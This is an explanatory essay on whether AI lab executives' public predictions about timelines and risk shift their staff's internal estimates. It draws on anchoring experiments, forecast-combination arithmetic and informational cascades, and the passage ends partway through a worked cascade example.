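# How executives' public predictions shape internal risk and capability estimates at AI labs

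## Leaders' public predictions and the labs' own estimates

AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI systems. Their leaders regularly predict in public when AI will reach some level of ability, what it will do then and how dangerous it may be. Their staff estimate the same things internally, and some of those estimates inform decisions about what to train and release. It is unclear whether, or how much, the leaders' predictions affect the staff's estimates, and no published study appears to measure the effect directly inside a lab. The available evidence comes from the labs' own disclosures, and from experiments and studies of other organisations that measured similar effects.

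Here, a public prediction is a statement a lab's leader makes outside the company about when AI will reach some ability, what it will do or how risky it is. An internal estimate is a judgement by the lab's staff about timelines, a model's abilities or its risks, whether or not the lab later publishes it.

Staff estimates can act as a check on a lab's leader. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its Astra model, after staff tested it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update was slightly worse on a few of the company's evaluations, as Constantin reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026). If evaluators had heard their chief executive describe the next model's capabilities for a year, and their reading of an ambiguous result had gradually moved towards that description, their estimate would add little to the chief executive's.

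### Three kinds of internal estimate

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. If a lab has forecasters, they make its timelines. Otherwise the job presumably falls to research managers, who have to plan around some date whether or not they trust it. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the company's dates for automating its research. He warned that they might be quite wrong, and added, "This is currently how we plan and organize." His remark appears in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

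Judgements of a model's abilities come from the evaluators who test it and the researchers who use it every day. According to Constantin, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said on stage in September 2026 that the company's models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. In 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's model Claude sped up their work by 20 to 40 per cent.

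Figures like these are partly direct measurements, but someone has to decide what they show. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and the figure counts effort, not results.) More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI concluded, by its own metrics, that it now had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A more sceptical evaluator could have concluded from the same figures that OpenAI did not have one yet.

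Safety teams make most judgements of risk, which cover what a model could help someone do, what it might do unprompted and whether the safeguards would hold. Labs tie some of these judgements to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a lab's safety policy requires stronger safeguards or more analysis. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk under its framework, and Kahn reports that preliminary evidence of the model's hacking ability led the company to tighten internal security further.

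A leader's views have little room to influence a test score. They have a lot of room to influence a forecast for 2028, which nobody can check until then, and perhaps the most to influence a judgement about a rare catastrophe, which may never be checked. This ordering is an inference from how the estimates work, and nobody has measured it at a lab. A leader's influence would not always make a lab less careful. A leader who talks up a model might lead evaluators to overrate it and so impose safeguards early, while one who plays down its dangers would push the lab towards less caution.

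### What the leaders are saying

The public predictions in circulation in early December 2026 include these:

- Altman, 6 December 2026. On a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity", as Stanciuc reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (2026). The singularity is the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. Altman attached no probability. On risk, he spoke of full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better versions of itself. His confidence that "nothing goes wrong for people is not super-high", he said, in a passage that Sanders (2026) quotes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

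- Altman, at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026. He said that by the end of 2028 data centres "could" contain more of the world's intellectual capacity than everything outside them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*.

- Altman, September 2025. He told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", as Fortune (2025) reported.

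- Altman and Pachocki, 8 June 2026. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that "our internal belief" is that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own researchers.

- Pachocki, 6 September 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote: "Based on internal results, I have a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He thinks the next few years are likely to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023. The same essay has the bluntest statement on risk in this list. Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

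- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, March 2025. Citing an essay of his, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By "powerful AI" the company means AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on its own for long periods. Anthropic gave no probability, and Redwood Research settled on about 50 per cent as a working interpretation.

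- Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, May 2026. He placed humanity in the foothills of the singularity and predicted a transformation a hundred times greater than the Industrial Revolution, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026).

None of these statements gives a percentage, so readers have to guess what odds the speaker meant by "could", "may", "strong expectation" or "very surprised". The predicted ability is often just as vague. Over eighteen months, Altman gave differing accounts of how close the singularity was. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said that the moment had arrived, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). In December he said humanity was on the eve of it. Sanders points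 out that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so perhaps only the metaphor changed. Still, an OpenAI employee who wanted to disagree with Altman about it would have trouble knowing how. A specific date such as March 2028 is easier to use, because anyone can plan around it.

### Five routes from the leader to the estimate

Suppose a chief executive says on a podcast that AI will automate her lab's research by 2028, and the lab then asks an engineer when he expects this to happen. Her statement could move the answers the lab collects closer to 2028 in any of five ways.

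- Anchoring is the pull of a number a person has just considered on the estimate that person then gives. The engineer's guess lands nearer to 2028 than it otherwise would, even if he thinks the chief executive has no idea.

- Deference means moving one's estimate towards another person's because one thinks that person knows something. The chief executive sees every team's results and the engineer sees only his own, so this can be perfectly reasonable.

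- Pressure on reports opens a gap between reported belief, which is what a person tells the organisation, and private belief, which is what the person would say with nothing to gain or lose. The engineer thinks 2033 and writes down 2029, because he would rather not be the one who doubts the plan.

- Targets and definitions change the question he is answering. Once 2028 is the company's goal, he may report the schedule instead of a forecast, or judge progress by whatever the company has decided to count as automated research. Altman made a substitution of this kind in public in autumn 2025. When someone asked him when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would happen, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and offered a goal instead, "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as told in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

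- Selection is a change in a group's average view caused by who joins and who leaves, with nobody changing their mind. People who find 2028 absurd never apply, or they quit, and the engineer is there to answer partly because he already agreed.

Anchoring and deference change what the engineer believes, while pressure on reports changes only what he writes down. An anonymous survey should therefore reveal some of the effect of that pressure. It would miss the effect of selection, because people who have left the lab would not be surveyed.

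### Why agreement proves little

If a survey found that a lab's staff expect automated research in 2028, just as their chief executive does, the chief executive's influence would explain the agreement. Two other explanations would also fit, even if the chief executive had no influence on the staff.

In one of them, the leader repeats what the staff found. OpenAI's leaders describe their own predictions this way. Pachocki rests his expectation on "internal results", and he and Altman call the March 2028 date an "internal belief". When Altman told developers in September 2026 that "we now have an AI research intern", the company had announced weeks earlier that its own metrics showed this. If the leaders' descriptions are accurate, the estimates came from the staff, but a leader who had arrived at a date by instinct could use the same phrases.

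The other explanation is that leaders and staff read the same evidence and separately reach the same view. Much of that evidence is public. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, and anyone can extrapolate the trend. Inside a lab, a leader and an engineer may have watched the same training run. They may also share an outlook common in their community, which isn't strictly evidence. Altman's full remark in December was that "the SF crowd is right" about the eve of the singularity, and the San Francisco AI crowd presumably includes many of his employees.

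A small example with invented numbers shows why agreement cannot separate these stories. Let E be the year the staff would name from the evidence alone, and L the year the leader names. Let w be the weight the staff give the leader, from 0 if they ignore the leader to 1 if they simply copy. The staff's answer S is then:

S = wL + (1 − w)E

A staff survey can show how much weight employees give their leader's prediction only if that prediction differs from the date they would estimate from the evidence alone. If both dates are 2028, staff will answer 2028 whatever weight they give the leader. If the evidence points to 2034 and the leader says 2028, staff who ignore the leader will answer 2034, those who give the leader half the weight will answer 2031, and those who copy the leader will answer 2028. Working out the weight also requires knowing the staff's evidence-based estimate, which in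 practice means having asked them before they heard the leader's prediction.

For the same reason, disagreement with a leader is weak evidence that staff estimates are independent. In the example, staff say 2031 and the leader says 2028, but the staff estimate has already moved three years toward the leader's.

Whether the leader or the lab published a number first is weak evidence of who influenced whom. Leaders give interviews far more often than labs publish surveys of their staff, so the leader's number will tend to come first even when the leader and staff are reacting to the same new model. Staff also report results that the leader turns into a prediction, which they then hear back with the leader's authority behind it. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published both Pachocki's essay and data on how its researchers use AI agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called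 it "RSI day at OpenAI". Nobody outside the company can tell from the two documents how much the data shaped the essay's forecast, or how much the forecast shaped what people chose to measure.

A clean test of whether a leader's prediction shifts a lab's estimates would require a prediction chosen independently of the evidence. No chief executive has offered to make one, but psychologists have run similar experiments since the 1970s by giving volunteers random numbers before asking them for estimates.

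## How a number heard first pulls a later judgement

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the best known of these experiments. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers to get a number between 0 and 100. Each volunteer said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. According to LitCharts' guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman's later book on judgement, the researchers had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65. The volunteers presumably knew that the number was irrelevant to the question, but those who got 10 gave a median estimate of 25 per cent, and those who got 65 gave a median of 45. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

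Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, worked out how to measure the effect. They collected estimates from people who had seen no anchor, took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers, and used these as the low and high anchors for other people. The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates of two groups shown different anchors, divided by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel it is:

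(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means that people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 means that their estimates moved as far as the anchor did.

If the pull is proportional, the index is the same thing as w, the weight that staff gave their leader in the earlier invented example. Suppose two groups would both name the year E from the evidence alone, and they hear the years L₁ and L₂. Subtracting one group's answer from the other's gives:

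S₁ − S₂ = [wL₁ + (1 − w)E] − [wL₂ + (1 − w)E] = w(L₁ − L₂)

E cancels, so an experimenter can measure the pull without knowing what the volunteers would have said on their own. A lab can't do this calculation because all its staff hear the same chief executive.

The basic effect has replicated well. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues reran four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found larger effects than the original study, though some of the increase may come from a different way of calculating effect size. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 effect sizes and found an average of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The average stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But they found weaker effects,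 or none, when the anchors were random numbers, so the wheel experiment is a poor guide to the typical size of the effect.

In incidental anchoring, a number merely appears nearby and nobody asks people to compare it with anything. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* argues that this effect does not replicate, and notes that David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new studies. So an engineer who half-hears "2028" on a podcast may not be anchored at all, while one whose manager asks whether his project will be ready before 2028 is much closer to the situation of the volunteers at the wheel.

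The effect also depends on whether the number refers to the quantity being estimated. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler found in 1997 that a suggested height for the Brandenburg Gate affected people's estimates of its height more than their estimates of its width. By the same logic, a leader's date for automated research should affect staff estimates of that date more than their estimates of other things, such as the chance of a catastrophe.

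### Estate agents and judges

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents to value a real house after visiting it and reading a packet of information. The packet gave some agents an asking price that was too high and others one that was too low. Agents who saw the high price gave higher valuations. Kahneman later put the anchoring index at 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for business students with no experience of property. The finance site interest.co.nz describes what appears to be the same study, and reports that 81 per cent of the agents said the listing price had no effect on their decision, compared with 63 per cent of the lay people. In a later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, the index for estate agents was 0.67.

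An asking price is some evidence of what a house is worth, though, so part of that pull may have been sensible. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) ruled out this explanation in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*. They gave practising judges and prosecutors, with 13 years' experience on average, the file of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. The file included a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and the researchers stated in the instructions that the number was random. The lawyers who saw nine months gave longer sentences than those who saw three.

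Some participants might not have believed the instructions, so the researchers ran another version in which participants set the demand themselves by throwing a pair of dice loaded to give three or nine. The participants were junior lawyers, though popular accounts tend to describe them as judges. In Kahneman's retelling, they gave sentences of about five months after a three and eight months after a nine, an index of roughly 0.5. *Blind or Biased?*, a review of this research (Englich, 2006), reports that 79 per cent of them said afterwards that the number was irrelevant to their sentence.

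Englich reports that experienced judges in these studies were as biased by the number as novices, but felt much more certain of their sentences. A judge's certainty was unrelated to how much the number had influenced that judge.

Newer work suggests that training and knowledge can reduce anchoring. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* describes two preregistered experiments (the researchers fixed their analysis in advance) in which some volunteers trained on a perceptual estimation task before seeing anchors. They anchored less than the untrained volunteers. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, those who felt they knew more about a subject also anchored less. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of Schley and Weingarten's paper, lists knowledge among the factors that weaken anchoring.

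These results may differ because the studies involved different kinds of expertise. Someone who trains on an estimation task can learn what the right answers look like. Judges have no objectively correct criminal sentence to compare theirs with, so thirteen years on the bench may teach a judge little about her own errors. Lab staff have had no feedback on forecasts for the 2030s either. This explanation is a guess that none of the studies tested.

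A lab can't avoid the problem by choosing forecasters who are naturally resistant to anchoring. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found no reliable way to measure how susceptible a person is.

### Who names the number, and who answers it

The speaker's authority seems to matter less than one would expect. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, 2004) describes an experiment in which judges with more than fifteen years' experience heard a non-expert, whom Englich identifies as a first-year computer science student, propose a sentence in a rape case. The student demanded either 34 or 12 months, and judges who heard the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer. Dividing that difference by the 22 months between the demands gives an index of about 0.36, the same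 as for the wheel. In other experiments, a journalist's question and a heckler shouting from the public seats also moved judges' sentences.

An anchor may still have more effect when it comes from an authority. In the metastudy, anchors that were less informative about the right answer had weaker effects, but *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* found no difference between relevant and irrelevant anchors. The courtroom studies established that a number can influence a judgement even when its source has no authority, so an engineer who has a low opinion of the chief executive's forecasts may still be influenced by them.

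When leaders name a month, the precision of the date can also affect how strongly it pulls later estimates. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* notes that more precise asking prices pull amateurs' judgements more strongly, while very precise ones, such as €978,781.63 for a house, can backfire with experts. "March 2028" is more precise than "later this decade", but probably not precise enough to backfire in the same way.

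Englich also describes an experiment in which defence lawyers read a rape case with a prosecutor's demand of either 12 or 34 months, then recommended a sentence themselves. Those who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences, even though their job was to argue for shorter ones. None of them said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor. When the researchers gave both numbers to judges, the prosecutor's demand affected the sentence mainly by shifting the defence lawyer's recommendation. Something similar could happen at a lab if a sceptic on the forecasting team, who would have said 2036 unprompted, hears the chief executive's forecast of 2028 and says 2033. Her colleagues would then take 2033 as the independent view.

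In a version of the shoplifting case where the defence spoke first and asked for one month, the prosecutor's number no longer had a detectable effect. The quality of the defence's arguments had no effect on the sentence, although participants could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones.

Warning people about anchoring does not seem to help, according to 1996 work by Timothy Wilson and colleagues that Englich cites. Asking them to argue against the number works better. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer took a used car to German car experts, suggested a high or low value for it, and asked some of them for reasons against that value. Those experts anchored less. "Consider the opposite" has become the standard remedy, and the metastudy likewise found that debiasing reduced the effect. The defence lawyers don't fit this easily, because their job already involves considering the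 opposite of the prosecutor's view. Perhaps it matters whether a person argues against the number itself or only against the side that proposed it.

### Competing explanations

Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens, and the main theories predict different effects when staff hear a forecast many times. The experiments above mostly exposed people to a number once, for a few minutes, though Mussweiler found in 2001 that an anchor could still pull estimates a week later. The discussion of repetition below is extrapolation from the theories.

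Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number in front of them, move away from it, and stop too soon. They gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate the same product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw the numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. Both medians were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

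On this account, an engineer who starts from 2028 considers later years until he reaches one he can't dismiss, and writes that down. If 2028 already seems possible to him, he may stay close to it. Repetition would matter only because it makes 2028 the year he starts from, so hearing the prediction on fifty podcasts would have little more effect than hearing it on five. More time to think should help him move further from 2028.

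Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested that last prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They ran four preregistered studies with 898 people, and limiting people's time did not strengthen anchoring in any of them. In the study on the lengths of rivers, high anchors led to estimates about 1,570 kilometres longer than low anchors, with or without a time limit. The test was imperfect because people with the time limit did not report feeling more rushed, although they answered in about half the time. The researchers want to discard the current version of the model, but they still think some theory of adjustment is the most promising approach.

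*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. Participants were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the largest adjustment allowed was 6 than when it was 15. If the same holds for staff surveys, a last option of "2035 or later" would make 2034 feel extreme, and more people would stay close to the leader's date.

Mussweiler and Strack proposed that this pull comes from selective recall, which they call selective accessibility. In their account, people decide whether the answer is above or below a number by imagining that the number is right and searching their memory for things that fit. They then remember those things most easily when they give their own estimate. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this by having lawyers sort words as incriminating or exculpatory straight after throwing the dice. Lawyers whose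 dice gave a high demand sorted the incriminating words faster than those whose dice gave a low one.

This theory predicts the strongest effect from repetition. Each time the engineer considers 2028, he would recall the training run that beat expectations, and the runs that stalled would come to mind less easily. Knowing more would not protect him, since he would have more supporting memories to find. Considering the opposite should work well, because it makes him search for the other memories too. But this theory has the weakest support of the leading ones. Röseler and colleagues regard it as falsified, citing work by Štěpán Bahník and by Adam Harris and colleagues, and the metastudy's results also fit adjustment better.

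According to Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how people use a scale but not what they believe about the thing they are judging. After thinking about 2028, a person feels that 2035 is a long way off. If she believes automated research is fairly distant, she might then write 2033 instead of 2038. On this view, only the most recent number should matter, so a year of podcasts would have no more effect than one mention just before the survey. A lab could test this by also asking staff a question that uses a different scale, such as how many of this month's tasks an AI could have done alone. If the anchor distorts only how people use years, the answers to that question should not change.

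Another account focuses on how unsure people are. In *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, Lee and Morewedge ran 11 preregistered experiments in which 3,552 adults estimated quantities such as hotel prices and the number of dots in a picture. The anchor moved people more when a wider range of answers seemed plausible to them. The metastudy's results fit this account too. This makes anchoring a particular concern for AI timelines, where a thoughtful person's plausible range can run from next year to the middle of the century.

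### Formats and framings in AI forecasts

Surveys about AI show how much an answer can depend on the question, even when no leader has said anything. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5 per cent. The institute's superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 1 per cent, and its subject experts gave 6. In a follow-up survey the institute asked members of the public to answer in the form "1 in X" instead, and gave them the odds of some rare events as examples, such as being struck by lightning. The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million:

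0.05 ÷ (1 / 15,000,000) = 750,000

The same public thus looked 750,000 times less worried. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The examples are anchors in the ordinary sense, tiny numbers that people had just read. The percentage format may also have distorted answers by making 1 per cent feel like the smallest sensible one. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' most common answer for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 per cent, though the median was around 15 per cent. Some of the people who answered 1 per cent may have meant "practically zero".

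AI researchers gave steadier answers to three versions of a question about extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The survey assigned the versions at random, and in 2023 each got a median of 5 or 10 per cent. But the versions differed in details such as whether the question set a limit of a hundred years, and none tested odds against percentages, so researchers might be just as sensitive as the public to that change. A leader who always states risk in whole percentages gives staff that scale along with the number.

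Hearing a number first can also shift people's estimates of the risk of other catastrophes. *What have I just done?*, a paper on anchoring and self-knowledge, cites a 1989 experiment by Scott Plous that found anchoring in people's estimates of how likely nuclear war was.

Large surveys of AI researchers ask about timelines in two ways. They either fix the year and ask for a probability ("how likely is this within 25 years?") or fix the probability and ask for a year ("when will this be 50 per cent likely?"). Grace and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, point out that the two are logically equivalent, since both ask for points on the same curve. Yet the two framings produced different answers to every prediction question in their survey. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found that researchers asked for a year gave timelines 57 per cent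 shorter than those asked for a probability. At that rate, an ability 20 years away under one framing would be less than 9 years away under the other. Of the possible predictors of a respondent's timeline that Zhang and colleagues tested, including demographics, only the framing was statistically significant.

Survey designers now handle this by splitting the sample, which reveals the problem but not which answer is better. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave each framing to half its respondents, and the survey *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also used both.

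Anchoring does not obviously explain why the whole timeline gets longer in these AI surveys, although Tversky and Kahneman reported something similar. They had one group name values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, that they were 90 per cent sure lay above or below the truth. They then showed the median values to a second group and asked for the odds that each lay on that side of the truth, which should have been 9 to 1. The median answer was 3 to 1. They suggested that the second group had started from even odds and had not moved far enough. In an AI survey, a pull towards even odds would make near dates seem too likely and distant ones too unlikely. Something else may be affecting AI timelines, but none of these surveys identifies it.

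Asking for more than one number may weaken anchoring. *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 732 people in which anchoring was weaker when people stated how likely each range of values was than when they gave only an average. Seeing an anchor first also narrowed people's distributions. A leader's date could therefore make staff more confident as well as shift their central guess, and a survey that collects only one year per person would miss the added confidence.

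### From the wheel to a timeline

Suppose a lab split its staff at random, asked one half whether automated research would arrive before or after 2027, asked the other half about 2037, and then collected everyone's own date. With an index of 0.36, the two groups' average answers would differ by:

0.36 × (2037 − 2027) = 3.6 years

In the earlier example of a single leader, the evidence pointed to 2034 and the leader said 2028. With the same index, staff estimates would move 0.36 × 6 ≈ 2.2 years earlier, to late 2031. A shift of that size could change which safeguards a lab thinks it has time to build.

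This calculation works less well for risk. Measured in percentage points, 1 per cent and 1 in 15 million differ by only about one point, although they imply completely different policies. For small probabilities, one would have to compare anchors and answers on a logarithmic scale, and the index of 0.36 from the wheel can't be used to predict the index on that scale.

There are several reasons to doubt that 0.36 holds for staff timelines either. Lab staff have their own evidence, including results nobody outside has seen, which should narrow the range of dates they find plausible. Most will have thought about the question before the latest interview, so the leader's number is rarely the first they have considered, and the shoplifting case suggests that an earlier number can keep a later one from having an effect. They also hear forecasts from colleagues, rival labs and online forecasters.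 Finally, they often hear the leader's date in passing, and the evidence on incidental anchoring suggests that this may have no effect.

Other differences push the figure up. Even insiders give wide ranges for anything several years away. The metastudy found that busy, distracted people anchor more, and much of a lab's staff probably fits that description. New employees may well have heard the chief executive's predicted date before forming their own. For a forecast about the 2030s, a figure in the range that Northcraft and Neale or Englich found would not be surprising, but this is a judgement based on other people's experiments.

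The biggest difference between a chief executive's predicted date and a number from a wheel of fortune is that the date carries information. An engineer who moves his own estimate two years towards it may therefore be right to do so.

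## When staff have good reason to follow a leader's forecast

A chief executive sees every team's results, knows how much computing power her company has contracted for and when it will arrive, and may have used a model for months before the public hears of it. She also decides how many people and chips go towards automating the lab's own research, so she is partly predicting her own decisions. An engineer who ignores her forecast to keep his own independent therefore loses useful evidence.

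AI labs have kept some large secrets. According to Buck's Redwood Research post *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months. People at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data.

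Events in autumn 2026 seemed to favour the insiders again. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone were still consistent with a single jump and otherwise steady progress, but that the unreleased models ruled this out. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised, since those with inside information had been saying loudly that timelines were short.

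This is a good argument for listening to insiders, but one success is a short track record. Buck points out that the reaction to ChatGPT surprised even the people who had built it, and that DeepSeek's v3 model was better than most staff at American labs seem to have expected. Insiders know little about what competitors are about to release.

Buck also guesses that getting a job at a leading lab would be about as informative to a well-connected outside researcher as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead. The lab employees he asked gave similar answers. Labs compartmentalise their secrets, but he thinks a technical employee still closes more than half of the information gap between that outsider and the chief executive. If both estimates are right, the chief executive's remaining lead over the employee is worth less than 2.5 months.

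That combines two rough guesses, and Buck was valuing information by how much it helps make AI go well, not by how much it helps forecast a date. Still, a ten-week lead seems a weak reason to move a forecast for the 2030s by several years. The best counterargument is that the one result that matters can arrive in those ten weeks. Buck also expects the lead to grow if a lab's own AI speeds up its research, because the lab would then make more progress each month and have less reason to release its best models.

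Buck thinks employees' biggest advantage over outsiders in judging risk is knowing how labs train models to behave well and what goes wrong when they do. Some employees told him that this knowledge had moderately changed their view of the danger, while others said it had made little difference. The people who do that training know it best, so a chief executive may have more reason to defer to her safety team about risk than the team has to follow her forecast.

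### How far to move

Suppose a lab's staff would forecast automated research for 2032 and their leader says 2027. If both estimates are unbiased, their errors are independent and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the best combination weights each one by its precision, which is one over its variance. With S and L for the two dates and σ for each one's standard deviation, the rule is:

combined date = (S/σ_S² + L/σ_L²) / (1/σ_S² + 1/σ_L²)

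Say the staff's standard deviation is four years and the leader's, because she has seen more, is three. The precisions are then 1/16 and 1/9, and the leader's share of the total is:

w = (1/9) / (1/16 + 1/9) = 0.64

The staff should move 64 per cent of the way from 2032 to 2027, to about 2028.8, or autumn 2028. They should also become more confident. The precisions add up to 25/144, so the new standard deviation is 12/5 = 2.4 years, smaller than either original one.

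This w is the same weight as in the earlier examples, so a lab that measured it among its staff could not tell from the number alone whether they were anchoring or deferring sensibly. The wheel of fortune had an anchoring index of 0.36. An engineer who thought the standard deviation of his leader's forecast was a third wider than that of his own would rightly give her forecast the same weight.

The rule needs adjusting if the leader's public dates are consistently too early or too late. She may be speaking to investors or stating a goal, which is how OpenAI has described some of its own dates. If the engineer thinks her dates are two years early, he should read 2027 as 2029 before applying the weights, which would give him about 2030. The arithmetic is only a guide to how the weights work, because real timelines have a long tail of late dates that a normal curve leaves out.

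### Counting the same evidence twice

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail at a lab, because leaders get much of their information from their staff. In the simplest case, a leader reads a forecast of 2032 in an internal survey, has nothing to add, and repeats it on a podcast. An engineer who treats this as a second opinion keeps his own estimate of 2032 but cuts its standard deviation from 4 years to 2.8. He is now more confident, although nobody has learned anything. This is double counting, which means treating a repeated opinion as new evidence when it rests on evidence already used.

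The leader might instead combine the evidence correctly. She has private evidence that points to 2027 with a standard deviation of three years, combines it with the staff's 2032, and announces 2028.8. Her forecast already reflects everything either side knows, so the staff should adopt it. If they average it with their own 2032 as though the two were independent, they count their own view twice and get 2029.6 with a standard deviation of 2.1 years, which is both too late and too confident. If the leader then reads a new staff survey and makes the same mistake, her standard deviation falls from 2.4 years to 1.6, again without any new evidence.

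Double counting always makes staff too confident, but it doesn't always move their predicted date towards the leader's. The direction depends on whose evidence they count twice. An engineer can avoid double counting only if he knows what the leader based the forecast on, and leaders rarely explain that on podcasts.

Asking more people helps less than it seems to, for the same reason. Suppose n people give estimates, each with variance σ², and every pair of estimates has errors with correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, then divides by n²:

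variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With no correlation, averaging 16 people's estimates would cut the variance to a sixteenth of one person's. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 8.5/16, so the 16 people are worth 16/8.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. As n grows, the variance approaches ρσ², which at this correlation is half of one person's variance, so a survey of a thousand employees would still be worth slightly less than two independent people.

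At a correlation of 0.1, the 16 people would be worth 6.4 independent forecasters, and no number of people would be worth more than 10. Nobody has published the correlation for a lab's staff, but it's unlikely to be close to zero, because staff watch the same training runs, talk to each other and listen to the same chief executive.

### How a group can stop using its own evidence

In some settings, people who reason well will ignore their own evidence altogether. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call this an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of "herd behavior" the same year. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues explain cascades with a line of people choosing between two options.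 Each person has a private clue that is right more often than not, and sees what earlier people chose but not their clues.

The line could be a lab meeting where research leads say, one after another, whether AI will automate the lab's research by 2028. Each lead's clue comes from their own project and is right 70 per cent of the time.

1. Ann's clue points to yes, so she says yes. Everyone can work out what her clue was.
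2. Bob's clue also points to yes, and he says yes. If it had pointed to no, the two clues would have cancelled out and he would have gone with his own, so his answer reveals his clue too.
3. Carol's clue points to no. She counts two clues for yes against one for no, and says yes. She would have said yes whatever her clue was, so her answer tells the others nothing.
4. Dan knows this. He has only Ann's and Bob's clues to add to his own, which puts him exactly where Carol was, and he says yes as well. So does everyone after him.

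If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their clues would have cancelled and Carol would have started afresh. A cascade begins as soon as such a pair agrees, and the chance that the pair is wrong is:

0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16 per cent

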